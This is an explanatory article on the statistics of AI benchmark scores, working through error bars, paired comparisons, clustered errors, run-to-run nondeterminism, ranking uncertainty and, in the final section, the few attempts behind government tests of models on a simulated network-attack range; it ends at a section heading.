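# Measuring the Capabilities of Frontier AI Systems: Accuracy, Robustness and Uncertainty in Evaluation Results

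## What an evaluation score estimates and how it can go wrong

An evaluation of an AI system is a test of what the system can do. For language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, the test is usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the responses. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, researchers use them to judge how fast the field is progressing, and companies look at them before they use a model.

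Benchmarks have had this kind of influence for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recalls a 1987 speech benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA, on which the leading AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods. Interest and funding largely disappeared for about 25 years. Funding returned after a neural network won by a wide margin in 2012 on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images.

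A benchmark score is the result of an experiment, and Miller (2024) argued in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that researchers should analyse it as one. For example, a developer might report that its new model scored 90% on a chemistry test by answering 180 of 200 questions correctly. What does the 90% estimate, and how far off could it be?

### From a question to a published claim

Evaluators call each question or task an item. The test's writers chose these 200 items from a much larger set of chemistry questions they could have written. If they took them all from first-year textbooks, the score measures ability in first-year chemistry.

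The model then attempts each item, and each attempt is called a run. Before the first run, the evaluators decide how to word the prompt, whether the model may search the web or execute code, and how much text it may produce before they cut it off. The software that implements these decisions is called the harness. Programming tasks need a substantial harness. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes one that fetches the code, supplies the task, calls the model, applies the model's change, runs the tests and produces the score.

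Scoring often requires judgment. The evaluators can compare answers with a key, have a chemist grade them, or use another model as a judge. They also need a rule for runs that crash. Suppose 10 of the 20 failures in the example were crashes. The score is 90% if the evaluators count the crashes as wrong, but 180 out of 190, or nearly 95%, if they drop them.

When each item is run more than once, evaluators also have to choose how to combine the results. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports results for coding agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools) run ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the problems on an average single attempt. The same records show that, given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% all five times.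 A hobbyist who can retry for free might care about the 52.9%, while the 15.5% is more relevant to a firm that wants to leave the agent unsupervised.

The last step that can go wrong is drawing a claim from the score. It is safe to say that a model correctly answered 180 of these 200 chemistry questions. Saying that it "is 90% accurate in chemistry" also covers questions that were not on the test, and saying that it "has the knowledge of a professional chemist" claims even more.

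An evaluation's estimand is the exact quantity it is meant to estimate, and the 90% could estimate several. It could estimate the model's accuracy on these 200 items, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls benchmark accuracy, or its accuracy on the wider population of chemistry questions they represent, which NIST calls generalized accuracy. Future Ethics, a research lab, considers this distinction directly relevant to anyone buying a system based on its scores. A safety team may instead want to estimate the best the model could do with good tools and skilled prompting. An error bar means little until the evaluators say which of these quantities they are estimating.

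### The range around 90%

Say the estimand is accuracy on chemistry questions of this kind. With a different 200 questions the model might have got 176 right, or 185. Sampling error is the error that arises because the evaluators saw only some of the items or runs they could have seen. The standard error is its typical size, and for items marked right or wrong, with one run each, the simplest formula is

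$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of items. Here *p*(1−*p*) is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Dividing by 200 gives 0.00045, and the square root of that is 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side, so the result is 90%, plus or minus about 4 points: from 85.8% to 94.2%. Because *n* sits under a square root, halving the range takes four times as many items.

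The formula assumes that the items are independent draws from a large pool. If 20 of them are about the same passage, they carry less information than 20 separate questions, and the evaluators need a wider, "clustered" standard error. The formula also needs a fair number of items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argued that formulas of this type, which rely on a bell-curve approximation called the central limit theorem, fail to give adequate error estimates on small benchmarks. For example, a model that gets 18 out of 20 also scores 90%, but the formula gives an interval that runs up to 103%. For a model that gets 20 out of 20, it gives no uncertainty at all. At 200 items the problem is small. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that behaves better in small samples, runs from 85.1% to 93.4%, which is close to the formula's interval.

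The 95% in a 95% confidence interval is how often the procedure produces an interval that contains the true accuracy. If a hundred laboratories each drew 200 fresh questions and computed an interval, about 95 of the intervals would contain it. Many readers mistakenly take the 95% as the probability that the true accuracy lies in the one interval they have, in this case 85.8% to 94.2%. Assigning that probability requires stating what one believed beforehand (a prior) and computing a credible interval. For 180 correct answers out of 200 and no strong prior opinion, the two kinds of interval nearly coincide, so the misreading does little harm here. It does more harm when there is good outside evidence about the model, because the confidence interval ignores that evidence.

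About 83% of repeat scores, not 95%, fall inside the first run's 95% confidence interval, because each repeat has sampling error too.

### When a second model scores 92%

Suppose a second model gets 184 out of 200, 2 percentage points more than the first. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, or about 3 points. The gap is smaller than that, so it is only weak evidence that the second model is better.

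A p-value is the probability that two equally accurate models would show a gap at least as large as the one observed. Here it is about 0.48, so such models would differ by 2 points or more, in either direction, in roughly half of all such comparisons. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the models are equal, and a small one does not mean the difference is large or useful. *NLPStatTest* (2020), which presents a toolkit for comparing language systems, quotes the American Statistical Association to that effect.

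Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, because the test may have had little chance of detecting one. That chance is the study's statistical power. With a standard error of 3 points, an observed gap has to reach about 6 points to count as significant. If the rival really is 2 points better, a comparison on 200 items will detect this only about one time in ten. The minimum detectable effect, the smallest real difference that the study would detect with 80% probability, is about 2.8 standard errors, or 8 points. Miller worked through a case in which detecting a 3-point difference took 969 items, even with the more efficient method of comparing models item by item (paired standard errors).

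Low power also means that significant results exaggerate the real gap. When the real gap is 2 points, the one comparison in ten that is significant shows a gap of at least 6. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) looked for low power in GLUE, then a popular collection of language tests. They estimated that on SST-2, a GLUE task with 1,821 items, a new model would have to beat the best existing one by 1.02 points for the improvement to be detectable with 80% power. Papers had claimed an average improvement of 0.57 points on that task.

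### Why a model gives different answers to the same question

Repeating the chemistry test with the same model and the same 200 questions would probably not give 180 again. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, which should make the output repeatable.

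In practice, the same prompt can produce different outputs even when a model always picks the most likely token. Computers round off numbers, and the rounding depends on the order in which they do the sums. That order can change with the number of user requests a server processes together, which varies with demand. Willison (2025) quoted an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab that identifies this varying load as the main reason nearly all hosted models are unpredictable in this way. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny numerical change can flip the choice, and everything after it may differ. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced similar divergences to numerical precision and noted that evaluators often neglect it. Engineers can remove the effect by running models in a slower, repeatable mode, for which LMSYS's *Towards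 Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34%. Agents' results can also vary because a tool responds late or a command times out.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary when the same evaluation is repeated. They ran it ten times for each combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 agent runs. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to 0 did not help, and Qwen3-32B in one harness still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Repeated runs typically diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and small early differences grew into different strategies.

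Lowering the temperature can also change what an evaluation measures. DeepSWE-preview's score fell from 31.4% at temperature 1 to 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2's hardly changed. Miller had advised against the practice on theoretical grounds, and these results support his advice.

Averaging repeated runs of an evaluation reduces only some of the noise in its score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from the model's varying answers to a given question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. For example, one model might always get the same 180 of 200 chemistry items right, while another has a 90% chance on every item. Both can score 180 on a single run, so one run can't distinguish them, and the formula gives both a standard error of 2.1 points. But the first model will score 180 on every repeat, so all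 of its uncertainty comes from the choice of items. The second model's score will vary by a couple of points between repeats. Averaging ten repeats cuts the second model's standard error to 0.7 points but leaves the first model's unchanged.

Real models fall in between. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in one harness, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between repeats. The simple formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points for one pass through 500 items at that score, so the model's own randomness made up only about a quarter of the variance (the square of the standard error). The rest depends on which problems are in the benchmark, and matters only to people who want to generalize beyond them. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where nobody wants to generalize beyond the list.

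Evaluators who repeat a test may also be tempted to publish only the best result. If they do this after running the chemistry test five times on the second imaginary model, luck alone will raise the published score by about 2.5 points on average.

### Bold type and error bars

These statistics are not new, and parts of the field once used them routinely. The Message Understanding Conferences of the early 1990s compared systems that extracted facts from text, and statistical testing was accepted practice there from the third conference on. Chinchor's *The Statistical Significance of the MUC-5 Results* reported the outcome of the fifth as groups of systems whose scores did not differ significantly. In 2000, Alexander Yeh's *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences* showed that many common tests wrongly treated the results of two systems as independent, and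 so understated how significant the differences were. Riezler and Maxwell (2005) warned translation researchers that comparing enough pairs of systems will produce some "significant" differences by chance.

Most researchers ran no significance test at all, which is a more basic problem. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing*, Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2018) reviewed the 180 experimental long papers at the field's main conference in 2017. Only 63 reported a significance test, and 21 of those did not name it. Many papers used the word "significant" to mean large. In machine translation, practice got worse. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) read 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that the share with significance tests peaked at 65% in 2011 and dropped sharply from 2016.

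Instead of using statistical tests, authors printed the highest number in each column of a results table in bold to claim the state of the art. This was still industry practice when Miller wrote in November 2024, with a few exceptions. Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, published confidence intervals, as did Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models, although Miller thought some of Meta's were too narrow and others too wide.

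More researchers took up the subject after that, but developers were slow to follow. *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025) observed that system cards, the documents developers publish alongside a model, still generally lacked intervals. It quoted Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who said that the company computed error bars internally but left them out of publications because of "bad historical convention and laziness" and because it was writing for a worldwide audience. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the 2026 edition of the machine-learning conference ICLR, still described adoption as uneven.

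### What more data cannot fix

Seryakov, a former particle physicist at CERN, argues in *The Missing Error Bars in AI Research That Nobody Talks About* that Miller's error bars cover statistical uncertainty but leave out the hidden biases in how researchers design an experiment. These biases cause systematic error, which pushes results in one direction and does not shrink with more data.

In the earlier example, the model scored 180 out of 200. If the answer key was wrong on 10 of the 20 items marked as failures, and the model had answered those 10 correctly, its real score on the test is 190, or 95%, which lies outside the interval of 85.8% to 94.2%. A test ten times as long with the same rate of faulty keys would again give 90%, with a narrower interval of plus or minus 1.3 points that still excludes the correct score, so the extra data would make evaluators more confident in a wrong result.

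Scoring rules can also distort a score, even when the answer key has no mistakes. Marie and colleagues took one system's Japanese-to-English translations and computed BLEU, a score based on overlap with a human translation, after splitting up and tidying the text in different ways. The score went from 25.5 to 27.8, although the translations were the same. Researchers often copied BLEU scores from earlier papers for comparison without knowing how the text had been prepared.

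One way to look for such errors is to change the setup and see whether the result changes. A result is robust if it changes little under reasonable changes to the prompt, harness, scoring rule or analysis. If rewording the prompt lowers the chemistry score from 90% to 82%, then "plus or minus 4" understated the developer's uncertainty. However, this check will not reveal a fault that every version of the setup shares.

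A test is valid for a claim (has construct validity) if it measures the ability the claim is about. If the 200 questions cover only textbook facts, the score is weak evidence of whether the model can plan a synthesis in a laboratory, and adding more textbook questions would not help. This is true even if the answer keys are perfect and the model scores 90% under every prompt anyone tries.

| Source of error | In the chemistry example | Shrinks with more items of the same kind? | Shrinks with more runs per item? | What else helps |
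|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | Another 200 questions would give another score | Yes | No | Drawing items from the whole subject |
| Randomness in the answers | A repeat gives 177 or 183 | Yes | Yes | Repeatable inference, at some cost in speed |
| Faulty answer key | Correct answers count as wrong | No | No | Having experts check the items |
| Restrictive harness | The model runs out of tokens in long calculations | No | No | Trying other limits, tools and prompts |
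| Leaked items | The model saw the questions in training | No | No | Writing new items and keeping them private |
| Mismatch between test and claim | Textbook recall passes for laboratory skill | No | No | A different test, or a narrower claim |

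## Comparing two models on GPQA Diamond

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a collection of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions designed so that a web search would not answer them. Evaluators usually run GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that expert checkers answered correctly but at most one in three non-experts did.

Vals AI, a company that tests models independently of their developers, had 138 models on its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard as of 1 September 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was first with 95.45% (189 correct answers), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was eighth with 93.43% (185 correct answers). The gap of 2 percentage points amounts to four questions. The leaderboard has no error bars, so it leaves open whether Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is better at questions of this kind.

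Miller gives formulas for comparing the two models. Most of the scores are multiples of 1/396, which suggests that Vals AI averaged two answers per question. Treating the scores as if they came from one answer per question simplifies the arithmetic and, if anything, makes the standard errors slightly too large.

### The error in each score

Like the simple formula for the chemistry test, Miller's formulas treat the questions as random draws from a larger population. For GPQA Diamond, that population would be all the graduate-level questions that could have passed the same filter. This is an idealisation, because nobody drew the 198 questions at random, but any claim about questions outside the test requires some such assumption.

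If $s_i$ is the score on question *i* and $\bar{s}$ is the average over all *n* questions, the standard error of the average is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2}$$

For answers marked right or wrong, the standard error is almost exactly the $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ of the chemistry example. It is 1.5 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with a 95% interval from 92.6% to 98.4%, and 1.8 points for Claude Opus 5, with a 95% interval from 90.0% to 96.9%.

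The general formula matters when answers can earn partial credit. Meta used the right-or-wrong formula for every test in its Llama 3 report, including those with fractional scores, which made some of its intervals too wide.

### Hard questions and bad luck

Miller writes the score on question $i$ as $s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$, where $x_i$ is the model's average score over infinitely many runs and $\epsilon_i$ is the random deviation from that average in a single run. If a model gets a question right 80% of the time, $x_i$ is 0.8, and any one run scores either 1 ($\epsilon_i = 0.2$) or 0 ($\epsilon_i = -0.8$).

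The variance of the overall score splits in the same way. With *K* runs per question it is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

where $\text{Var}(x)$ reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model, and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$ is the average variance due to luck within a question. As in the chemistry example, extra runs shrink only the second term.

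Miller calculates the gain for a test whose questions are spread evenly from impossible ($x_i = 0$) to certain ($x_i = 1$). The first term is then 1/12. A question with success rate *x* has a luck variance of *x*(1−*x*), which averages 1/6, so with one run the two terms add up to 1/4. Two runs per question cut that total by a third, four runs by half, and six by five ninths. More runs can never cut it by more than two thirds, so the standard error can fall by at most 42%.

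The gain from more runs can be even smaller on real tests. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran seven models five times each on 100 programming tasks. Intervals that covered only random variation between runs ranged from ±0.4 to ±1.9 points, while those that covered the choice of tasks ranged from ±3.3 to ±5.5. Reducing the uncertainty would have taken more tasks, since more runs would hardly have helped.

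When a model answers each question several times, Miller recommends averaging the runs for each question first, then computing the standard error from those averages. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs most models 16 times on the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, for 3,168 answers per model. It measured Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Putting all 3,168 answers into the simple formula would give 0.9 points instead, because it would make the common mistake of counting each run as a new question.

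Anthropic had reported 65% for the same model, more than three standard errors from Epoch AI's result. Epoch AI attributed the discrepancy to different evaluation settings. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the developer reported 86.4% and Epoch AI 84.8%. This gap is smaller than the standard error of 2.6 points, so chance could easily explain it.

Miller describes one way to remove the luck entirely. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with its first token, evaluators can use the probability it gives to the correct letter as the score. This doesn't work for Vals AI's test, which asks the models to reason step by step before they answer.

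Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 as another way to reduce variance. For true/false questions with the same even spread of difficulty, it turns a question the model got right 60% of the time into a certain success and one it got right 40% of the time into a certain failure. This removes the luck term but triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance for a single run at normal temperature, and repeats can no longer reduce it. The average score can also change. If success rates range evenly from 1/3 to 1, the average is 67% at normal temperature and 75% at temperature 0.

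### Questions that come in groups

Some tests contain groups of related questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably miss several questions about it. MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

Clustered standard errors, which Miller borrows from the social sciences, allow for this:

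$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} d_i\,d_j}$$

Here $d_i$ is the score on question *i* minus the overall average, and the sum runs over every pair of questions from the same group. If questions in a group tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products cancel out and the formula returns the ordinary standard error. Miller computed both versions on real results from Anthropic's models:

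| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

A ratio of 3.05 means that DROP's 9,622 questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. The correction hardly mattered for RACE-H, another reading test, which has about three questions per passage. The ratio is hard to guess in advance but easy to compute from the results.

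Vals AI reports no groups of related questions for GPQA Diamond. If one writer contributed several questions on the same narrow topic, the true errors would be somewhat larger than 1.5 and 1.8 points.

### Comparing question by question

If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{1.5^2+1.8^2}$, or 2.3 points. The 2-point lead is smaller than that, and its 95% interval runs from −2.5 to +6.5.

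But both models answered the same 198 questions. If the sample happened to contain some unusually nasty ones, they probably lowered both scores, and that part of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Miller therefore recommends taking the difference on each question and computing the standard error of those differences. The result is the same as

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

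where *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. The more the models agree about which questions are hard, the larger *r* is and the narrower the interval becomes. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance, since it takes no extra runs.

The leaderboard gives only totals, so the correlation between Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 5 is unknown. It depends on how many of their 9 and 13 mistakes were on the same questions. Here are three possibilities, calculated from the totals:

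| Both wrong | Only Gemini wrong | Only Claude wrong | Correlation | Standard error of the gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 0.04 | 2.3 points | 0.50 |
| 6 | 3 | 7 | 0.53 | 1.6 points | 0.34 |
| 9 | 0 | 4 | 0.82 | 1.0 point | 0.125 |

The p-values come from the exact form of McNemar's test, which leaves out the questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Each p-value is the probability that a fair coin would split the remaining questions at least as unevenly. In the last row, four questions remain, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gets all of them right. Four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight, so even this most favourable case isn't significant. The standard-error formula would make it just significant, because its normal approximation is inaccurate with so few disagreements. On a single pass through a test of any length, a lead of fewer than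 six questions cannot be significant at the 5% level.

Vrdoljak and colleagues had task-by-task results, so they could compare the models properly by pairing their results on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% on their benchmark and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%, with a correlation of 0.42 between the two models' task results. The paired 95% interval for the 3.6-point gap ran from −1.4 to +9.7, a half-width of about 5.5 points. Without pairing, the half-width would have been about 7.2 points.

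Neither interval accounts for the researchers' decision to discard and repeat runs that hit a limit on steps or output. They discarded 27 of Claude Opus 5.5's runs for this reason and none of GPT-6 Astra's. If they had counted those 27 as zeros alongside the 500 scored runs, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored about 64% and its lead would have almost disappeared.

### How many questions would be enough

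Before running a test, evaluators can calculate whether it is long enough to find the difference they care about. Miller's formula for the number of questions is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

$\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. For a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85. The term $\omega^2$ is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the models' underlying success rates. The $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances from random variation between runs on the same question, and they are divided by the numbers of runs, $K_A$ and $K_B$.

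Miller's example sets the variance from luck to zero, $\omega^2$ to 1/9 and $\delta$ to 3 percentage points. The formula then gives 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03², or about 969 questions, and he concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000.

This example appears to contain an error. Miller calculates the variance of the difference as 1/9, assuming that each model's success rates have a variance of 1/12 and that the two correlate at 0.5. Under those assumptions, his paired formula gives 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12. A variance of 1/9 would fit a correlation of one third. With 1/12, the required number of questions is 727. His advice to aim for 1,000 still seems sensible, since chance also affects results on real tests.

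He also applies the formula in reverse to a test of 198 questions, which is the size of GPQA Diamond, although he doesn't name it. Going from one run per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. (With 1/12 in place of 1/9, it falls from 12.9 to 6.8.)

These figures are for models that get about half the questions right. Stronger models' scores have less variance. If two models are each 90% accurate, with one run each and a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the variance of the difference on a question is 0.09 + 0.09 − 0.09, or 0.09. By Miller's formula, the minimum detectable effect is then 2.8 × √(0.09/198), or 6 points, though Miller does not give this figure himself.

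At 95% accuracy, the same calculation gives 4.3 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is 4.5 points from a perfect score, so another model would have to answer nearly every question correctly for the test to reliably show that it was better. Evaluators would need about 1,000 similar questions to detect a gap the size of the one between Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 5. Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models because scores have saturated. Artificial Analysis, which publishes another widely used set of rankings, now lists it as a legacy evaluation on its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page.

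A larger gap between two models can be weaker evidence than a smaller one, because precision depends heavily on the number of questions in the test. Miller illustrates this with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought scores 3.1 points higher on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, and 2.7 points higher on MGSM. Galleon scores 2.5 points higher on MATH, which has 5,000 questions. Only Galleon's lead on MATH is statistically significant, even though Dreadnought leads on two of the three tests.

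### How to read overlapping error bars

Two models' scores can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals are correct and overlap, so the common practice of checking for overlap is a poor test. If both scores have the same standard error, the intervals overlap until the gap between the scores reaches 3.92 standard errors. But the difference is already significant at 2.77 standard errors in an unpaired comparison, and at 1.96 in a paired comparison with a correlation of 0.5.

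On the programming benchmark of Vrdoljak and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5%, with an interval from 42.8% to 50.2%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.0%, with an interval from 35.7% to 44.3%. These intervals overlap, but the paired interval for the difference runs from +1.6 to +10.5 and excludes zero. Gemini 3.8 Flash and the next model down, Qwen 3.8 Max, also have overlapping intervals but a paired interval that excludes zero.

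If the interval for a difference includes zero, the two models aren't necessarily equal. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 5, with a correlation of about 0.5, the interval runs from roughly −1 to +5 points, so the data fit a 4-point advantage as well as they fit a tie.

*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026) reports that when developers draw error bars at all, they nearly always extend them by one standard error in each direction. Such a bar covers the true value only about 68% of the time, so readers who take it for a 95% interval will think the result is about twice as precise as it is. If two independent scores have equal standard errors and their bars just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16.

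Many charts also lack an explanation of what their error bars represent. Arawjo found that Scale AI printed a "±" without explaining it, and that Anthropic said its bars came from "bootstrap sampling within problems" without saying whether they were standard errors or intervals. Epoch AI's documentation describes a "confidence interval" of plus and minus one standard error. Arawjo found clearly labelled 95% intervals only in the time-horizon estimates of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

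Miller recommends publishing standard errors in parentheses beneath each score. Arawjo accepts this, since a labelled number in a table is hard to misread, but he objects to drawing standard errors as bars. He would instead draw 95% intervals that fade at the ends, so that readers don't treat the ends as sharp cutoffs.

### Ranking more than two models

The 138 models on Vals AI's leaderboard form 9,453 pairs. If all the models were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about 470 "significant" differences.

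Holm's correction is a standard way to keep the chance of any false positive across a set of comparisons to at most 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by the number of comparisons, the next by one fewer, and so on. It then accepts results as significant in that order, stopping at the first adjusted p-value above 0.05. The correction reduces the power of each comparison.

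Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied the correction for multiple comparisons to all 36 pairs of nine models, using scores from Meta's Llama 3 report on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-4o. By the simple formula, all three would have been significant without the correction, with p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03. Chandrahas had access only to published averages and so couldn't pair the results by question. A paired analysis might well have found more of these gaps significant.

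A single comparison between two models needs no correction if the reader chose them before seeing any scores, but it does need one if the reader chose them because they ranked first and second, since luck helped determine those ranks.

A model's rank can also be given an interval. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) does this by testing every pair of models and counting how many are significantly better or worse than each one. Among 15 models, if three are significantly better than a given model and five are significantly worse, the interval for its rank is 4th to 10th.

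On GPQA Diamond, such intervals would be very long. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 again, none of the 16 models just behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is significantly worse than it, even without a correction, so its rank could be anywhere from 1st to at least 17th. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page lists a newer leader, GPT-6 Astra, which takes the first two places at two different settings with 96.3% and 96.1%, a difference of less than half a question.

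Neuhof and Benjamini tried their method on 15 models that had answered MMLU questions from 57 subjects under 100 wordings of the prompt. They took 100 questions per subject, for a total of 570,000 answers per model. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, each model's interval covered a single rank. The intervals were wider and overlapped when they used the 57 subjects as the observations instead, and three models could have been fourth.

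The scores were identical in both analyses. The first describes only these questions and prompts, and Neuhof and Benjamini warn that it ignores the links between answers, much as pooling runs does. The second estimates how the ranking might change with new subjects, which is closer to what most readers of a leaderboard want to know. Changing the prompts mattered much less than changing the subjects. In 27 of the subjects, including virology, almost all the models were statistically indistinguishable.

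To focus on differences large enough to matter, they also counted only leads that were demonstrably greater than 2 points, and the ranks overlapped in every version of the analysis. If each model's interval has a 95% chance of covering its true rank, at least one interval in the set will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Anyone who picks the winner after looking at the results needs wider, "simultaneous" intervals, which have a 95% probability of covering all the true ranks together.

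### Would a regression be better?

Kuhn and Couch, who work at the statistical software company Posit, think evaluators should not be using Miller's formulas in the first place. Kuhn and Couch (2025), in *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, call his paper "not wrong statistically, but very myopic", because generalized linear models have handled nearly all these problems for half a century. In the simplest version, for right-or-wrong answers, such a model assumes

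$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{ease of the question} + \text{strength of the AI model}$$

where *p* is the probability of a correct answer. Software estimates all the terms together. It can deal with repeated runs and partial credit, and it also estimates how hard each question is.

In Kuhn and Couch's example, three AI models each answered 25 programming questions three times, and graders marked the answers as incorrect, partly correct or correct. They estimated that the odds of a better grade were 1.73 times as high for Claude 4 Sonnet as for GPT-4.1 (95% interval 0.92 to 3.26, p = 0.156). A Bayesian version of the same regression gave a 92.1% probability that Claude 4 Sonnet was better. The Bayesian statement is easier to understand, which is why Kuhn and Couch prefer it, but the evidence behind it is the same. Halving the p-value gives 0.078, and subtracting that from 1 gives 92.2%, almost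 the same probability. A reader who sees only "92% probability" may not realise that the result is inconclusive by a conventional test.

When two models answer the same questions, Miller's paired differences already remove the effect of each question's difficulty, so a regression would probably change little. A regression is more useful in complicated experiments, such as those where some runs are missing or where prompts and tools vary as well as models. NIST has used regressions of this family to compare 22 models.

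The simple version assumes that one model's advantage, measured in log-odds, is the same on every question. The results of Vrdoljak and colleagues fit this assumption badly. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were at least 40 points apart on 14 of the 100 tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra on six. A regression could allow for such differences with an extra term for each combination of model and task, but evaluators would have to know to include it.

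## Ten attempts at a simulated network attack

Scores on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions had wide error bars. Tests of dangerous abilities often have far less data, because each attempt is long and each test is expensive to build. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models on an attack against a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty.

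In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In July, a joint assessment by AISI and its US government counterpart, CAISI (2026), reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had finished in 1 of 10 attempts and that the best result for any model was 7 of 10.

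| Model | Finished | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3 to 45% |
| Best result by July 2026 | 7 of 10 | 35 to 93% |

One success shows that a model can finish this range in this setup, but how often it does so is much less certain. If attempts are independent and the true success rate is 30%, ten attempts will produce at least one success 97% of the time. If the true rate is 7%, the lower end of the interval, they will do so only about half the time.

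### Why the usual formula fails

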